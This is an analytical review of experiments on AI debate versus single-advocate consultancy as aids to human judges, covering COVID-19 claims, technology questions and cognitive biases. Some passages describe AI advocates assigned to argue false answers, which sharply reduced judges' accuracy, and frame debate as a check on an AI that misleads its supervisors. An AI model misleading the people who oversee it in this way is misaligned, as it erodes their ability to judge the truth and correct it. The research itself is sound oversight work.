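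Early results with human judges were mixed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) cites a 2022 experiment in which debate did not make judges more accurate. Michael and colleagues asked judges about science fiction stories that only the experts had read. With human experts, judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies. With GPT-4 instead, the figures were 78 and 80 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate did better than consultancy, with human judges reaching 88 per cent accuracy in debates.

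Unlike most audiences, the judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment knew which of the debaters' quotations were accurate, because the software marked the ones that came from the story. The judges also had no earlier opinion to defend.

### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose COVID-19, a subject on which people do have opinions. They recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. These judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones.

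GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant. Each session lasted three rounds, and judges could ask questions in both formats. The AI systems could cite a prepared collection of web pages, which included misinformation for the false side. The judges had no access to the scientific articles behind the claims.

| Judges' views | Format | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
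| Mainstream | Debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream judges and sceptics both became about seven points more accurate after debate. After consultancy, mainstream judges became less accurate and sceptics more accurate. As a result, mainstream judges' final accuracy was 15.2 points higher after debate than after consultancy. Among sceptics the difference was only 4.7 points, which could be due to chance.

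Mainstream judges seem to have been easier than sceptics to talk out of a correct answer. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, mainstream judges who had started out right stayed right in 39.5 per cent of sessions, compared with 60.9 per cent for sceptics. People who distrust official accounts of the pandemic may also distrust a chatbot, which helps them when the chatbot is wrong. But when Rahman and colleagues tested directly whether the advantage of debate depended on people's views, the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

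A more serious problem is that the two formats had different judges. All 68 people did the consultancies first. The researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more careful on average, and they had already practised. Their initial accuracy was 63.2 per cent overall, compared with 61.4 per cent in the consultancies, so they didn't know much more about the claims, but careful people may learn more from the same arguments. Comparing the debates with the consultancies of the same 51 people would remove the effect of selection, but not the effect of practice.

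Debate also brought judges' confidence closer to their accuracy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between how confident someone was and whether they were right, so lower is better. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after consultancy, in which judges talked to a single advocate. Always reporting 50 per cent confidence would have scored 0.25, better than the judges did after consultancy.

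### Ten technologies that few people know about

A year later, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reported five experiments with a total of 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten scientific and technical topics, such as quantum computers, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft.

Participants first chose between two general statements, for instance that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. Their choice showed whether their general belief was correct. They then answered a narrower question, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s (it did) or only funded research that it later abandoned as unviable. In the debate on this question, one system pointed out that Concorde had entered commercial service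 in 1976, while the other argued that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist.

Each person took part in only one format and answered the narrow question again at the end. A third group read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. People also rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

| Format and general belief | People | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
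|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | 57 | 73 |
| Correct belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% | 58 | 73 |
| Mistaken belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% | 57 | 74 |
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Correct belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% | 55 | 66 |
| Mistaken belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% | 61 | 70 |
| Debate, related question, all | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 | 57 |
| Correct belief | 41 | 73.2% | 70.7% | 58 | 64 |
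| Mistaken belief | 48 | 31.3% | 47.9% | 49 | 51 |

The increase from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate was statistically significant, but the small decrease after consultancy was not. People with a mistaken general belief gained the most from debate, but they had more room to improve and still got more than half of the answers wrong afterwards. None of the changes within the smaller belief groups was significant after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests.

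The consultant raised people's confidence by 16 points without improving their accuracy, while the debate raised confidence by 10 points. People's sense of having learned something is therefore a poor guide to whether a single AI advocate has helped them. Confidence was more informative after a debate. When Carro and colleagues combined two groups of debate readers, 61 per cent were right overall, compared with 75 per cent of those who were at least 85 per cent confident. People who had been less confident beforehand gained about four points more than the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

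### Comparing the final accuracies

People improved significantly with debate but not with a single advocate, which does not establish a difference between the formats. Comparing them directly, 57.6 against 48.75 per cent, gives a gap of 8.9 points with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −6 to 24, so chance could explain it.

Accuracy rose by 16.3 points in the debate group and fell by 2.5 in the consultancy group, an apparent advantage of almost 19 points for debate, but more than half of that comes from the debate group's lower starting accuracy. The debate group included a larger share of people with mistaken general beliefs, and those people started with lower accuracy than their counterparts in the consultancy group. The researchers also seem to have recruited for each format separately. They paid consultancy participants £11.48 an hour on average and debate participants £16.93,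 which may have affected who took part or how hard they tried.

The debate probably did move people towards the truth, although a low starting score can also rise without any learning. If many first answers were guesses and the group was unlucky, a second round of guessing would bring its score closer to 50 per cent. But people who guess again should be as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. In the debate group, 19 of the 54 people who started out wrong changed their answer, compared with 4 of the 38 who started out right, and guessing would rarely produce such a large difference.

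Its effect was probably smaller than 16 points, though. In two of the other experiments, people read a debate and answered again before discussing it. Adding these participants gives 324 debate readers, whose accuracy rose 10 points, from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent. That final score is clearly better than guessing, unlike 53 right answers out of 92. The gap between these readers and the consultancy group is also about 10 points, with an interval of roughly −2 to 22.

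Rahman and colleagues also found a gap of 10 points in final accuracy (70.1 compared with 60.0 per cent), as did Michael and colleagues with human debaters. Each comparison has different weaknesses, so debate probably does lead to more accurate judgments than consultancy. But debate showed no advantage with GPT-4 in 2023, so the gap may not be 10 points every time.

### Protecting right answers

We can also use the published percentages to work out where the advantage comes from. The next table separates people who started out right from those who started out wrong.

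| Questions and format | Started right, stayed right | Started wrong, ended right |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 85% | 45% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 69% | 46% |
| Technologies, debate (92 people) | 89% | 35% |
| Technologies, consultancy | 56% | 41% |

In both experiments, a single advocate corrected at least as many mistaken people as a debate did, but it also talked far more people out of correct answers. Adding a rival helped mainly by keeping people from being misled.

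This is probably because someone who starts out right always has an advocate for their view in a debate, so the false argument never goes unanswered.

### An advocate that is usually right

The comparison therefore depends heavily on how often the consultant argues for the false answer. Rahman and colleagues report enough detail to separate the two cases.

| What judges heard | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
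|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant arguing for the correct answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Consultant arguing for the wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| Debate | 448 | 63% | 70% |

People were much more accurate after hearing a single advocate argue for the right answer than after hearing a debate, and much less accurate when the advocate argued for the wrong one. On these figures, an advocate that was right about 70 per cent of the time would leave people as accurate as a debate did, and one that was right 90 per cent of the time would bring their accuracy to about 79 per cent.

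Many current AI systems would do better than 70 per cent on such questions if nobody told them what to argue. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) raise the related objection that consultancy can look artificially weak when researchers force the consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse. For someone with a factual question, the practical alternative to a debate is often an ordinary chatbot that tries to answer correctly.

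Michael and colleagues chose the half-and-half assignment to model the worst case, an AI system that misleads its supervisors. The case for debate is strongest when nobody knows how reliable a single adviser would be, or when the adviser has an incentive to argue for one side, as a political campaign's chatbot does. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people trusted an AI more after it had been right several times, so an adviser with a good record would probably help people more when right and harm them more when wrong.

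False advocates were weak in early experiments, but this may also have been temporary. In 2023, judges were right 87 per cent of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and 74 per cent when it argued for the right one, perhaps because its lies were easy to catch. Two years later, with different questions, GPT-4o reduced judges' accuracy from 61 to 37 per cent when it argued for the wrong answer.

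### Chatting, reading and hearing more

Carro and colleagues' two formats differed in how judges interacted with the AI, as well as in whether it faced an opponent. People in the consultancy group exchanged messages with the AI and could ask it questions, while people in the debate group read a finished transcript. Questions might help a judge expose a weak argument, but the consultant also learns from them which doubts to address.

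This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Rahman and colleagues allowed questions in both formats and found a similar gap. In the conspiracy experiments, a single written message also had most of the effect of a full dialogue. Khan and colleagues included both an interactive consultancy and one that people only read. Adding a read-only consultancy for the newer questions would settle whether the difference explains the gap there.

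Debate readers also received more material. Each debater and each consultant had three turns of up to 100 words, so a debate could contain 600 words of argument and a consultancy only 300. Debate's advantage may therefore come partly from readers learning more about the subject. Michael and colleagues made the amounts equal by giving the consultant twice the space, but all the extra words then supported one side.

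Arnesen and colleagues describe a better comparison, which they call double consultancy. The judge hears two consultants argue for opposite answers, but neither responds to the other. If judges did as well after this as after a debate, the benefit would come from hearing both cases rather than from the rebuttals. If they did worse, the difference would show how much the rebuttals help. The comparison would also help separate the benefit of the arguments from any caution judges feel because they know each system has an assigned side.

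### Related questions and group votes

Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions, because people who then answered a related question were right about as often (58.4 per cent) as people who answered the debated one (57.6 per cent). But 58.4 per cent was not significantly better than guessing. The interval for the difference between the two groups ran from −15 to 13 points, so the benefit could have carried over fully or hardly at all.

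Some transfer would be unsurprising, because the questions on each topic depended on the same fact. A reader who learns that supersonic airliners existed can work out that an accident in 2000 probably involved a commercial flight rather than a test flight. This is different from becoming better at judging arguments in general. Rani and colleagues looked for that general improvement in their misinformation dialogues and did not find it.

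Group votes produced the highest accuracy in these experiments. The researchers sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted each group's majority answer. The share of groups with the right answer rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. With votes weighted by confidence, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

The researchers formed these groups afterwards from existing answers, so the members never met or voted together. The result is close to what we would expect if three people judged independently, each with a 58.6 per cent chance of being right, since their majority would be right about 63 per cent of the time. Voting makes better use of what people learned from a debate, but it doesn't show that they learned more. Weighting votes by confidence added less than three percentage points, or two of the 72 groups.

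After a debate, 127 people discussed the question in small groups for three to ten minutes. Discussion did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. An organiser who wants accurate verdicts should probably collect them before the discussion starts.

Carro and colleagues also had language models judge debates, with much less consistent results. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, was right 85 per cent of the time before the debates and 79 per cent afterwards. Models often have the right answer already, so a debate can do little except make them less certain of it. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model's verdicts predict a human audience's.

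### Older findings that fit, and ones left untested

Jarrett and Sherriffs expected a debate to push people further towards the side they already favoured. There was little sign of this in the AI debates on factual questions. COVID-19 sceptics gained as much accuracy as people with mainstream views, and people with mistaken beliefs about technology moved towards the correct answer. The technology questions are an easy test because few people have strong feelings about quantum computers. The COVID-19 claims are a harder test, but many were so narrow that a sceptic could accept the truth about them without giving up a general view of vaccines.

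Druckman's finding that a strong argument beats several weak ones fits the results better. If the true side of a factual question usually has the stronger arguments, a debate should favour it even when both advocates are equally able. However, the improvements were modest, and people also respond to things other than the evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that changing how one side presented its case moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, whether or not it was right. Judges in that study were right 63 per cent of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41 per cent when it did not, but the correct side went first in only two of the four stories, so differences between the stories may explain the gap.

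The debates can't show whether refuting an opponent works better than ignoring one, because both debaters were free to refute and nobody varied whether they did. They don't test inoculation either, because people gave their post-debate answers once both sides had finished, and those answers can't show whether an early rebuttal protected anyone from a later attack. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of a single AI advocate's effect disappeared within ten months. Nobody knows whether a debate's effect lasts longer, because people answered straight after it.

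The largest gap concerns questions without a correct answer, where debate cannot have the benefit of protecting right answers. Carro and colleagues avoided politically polarised topics because they could not have measured accuracy on them, and Michael and colleagues warn that debate might work differently on political or ethical issues.

A single debate could test both kinds of judgment. Two AI advocates could argue about the 20-mile-an-hour limit, and researchers could ask the audience, before and after the debate, how far a car travels while stopping, how much longer bus journeys would take and whether the council should adopt the limit. The first two answers can be checked. The results could show that the debate made people more accurate about stopping distances and delays without changing their support for the limit, or that it changed their support without improving their knowledge.
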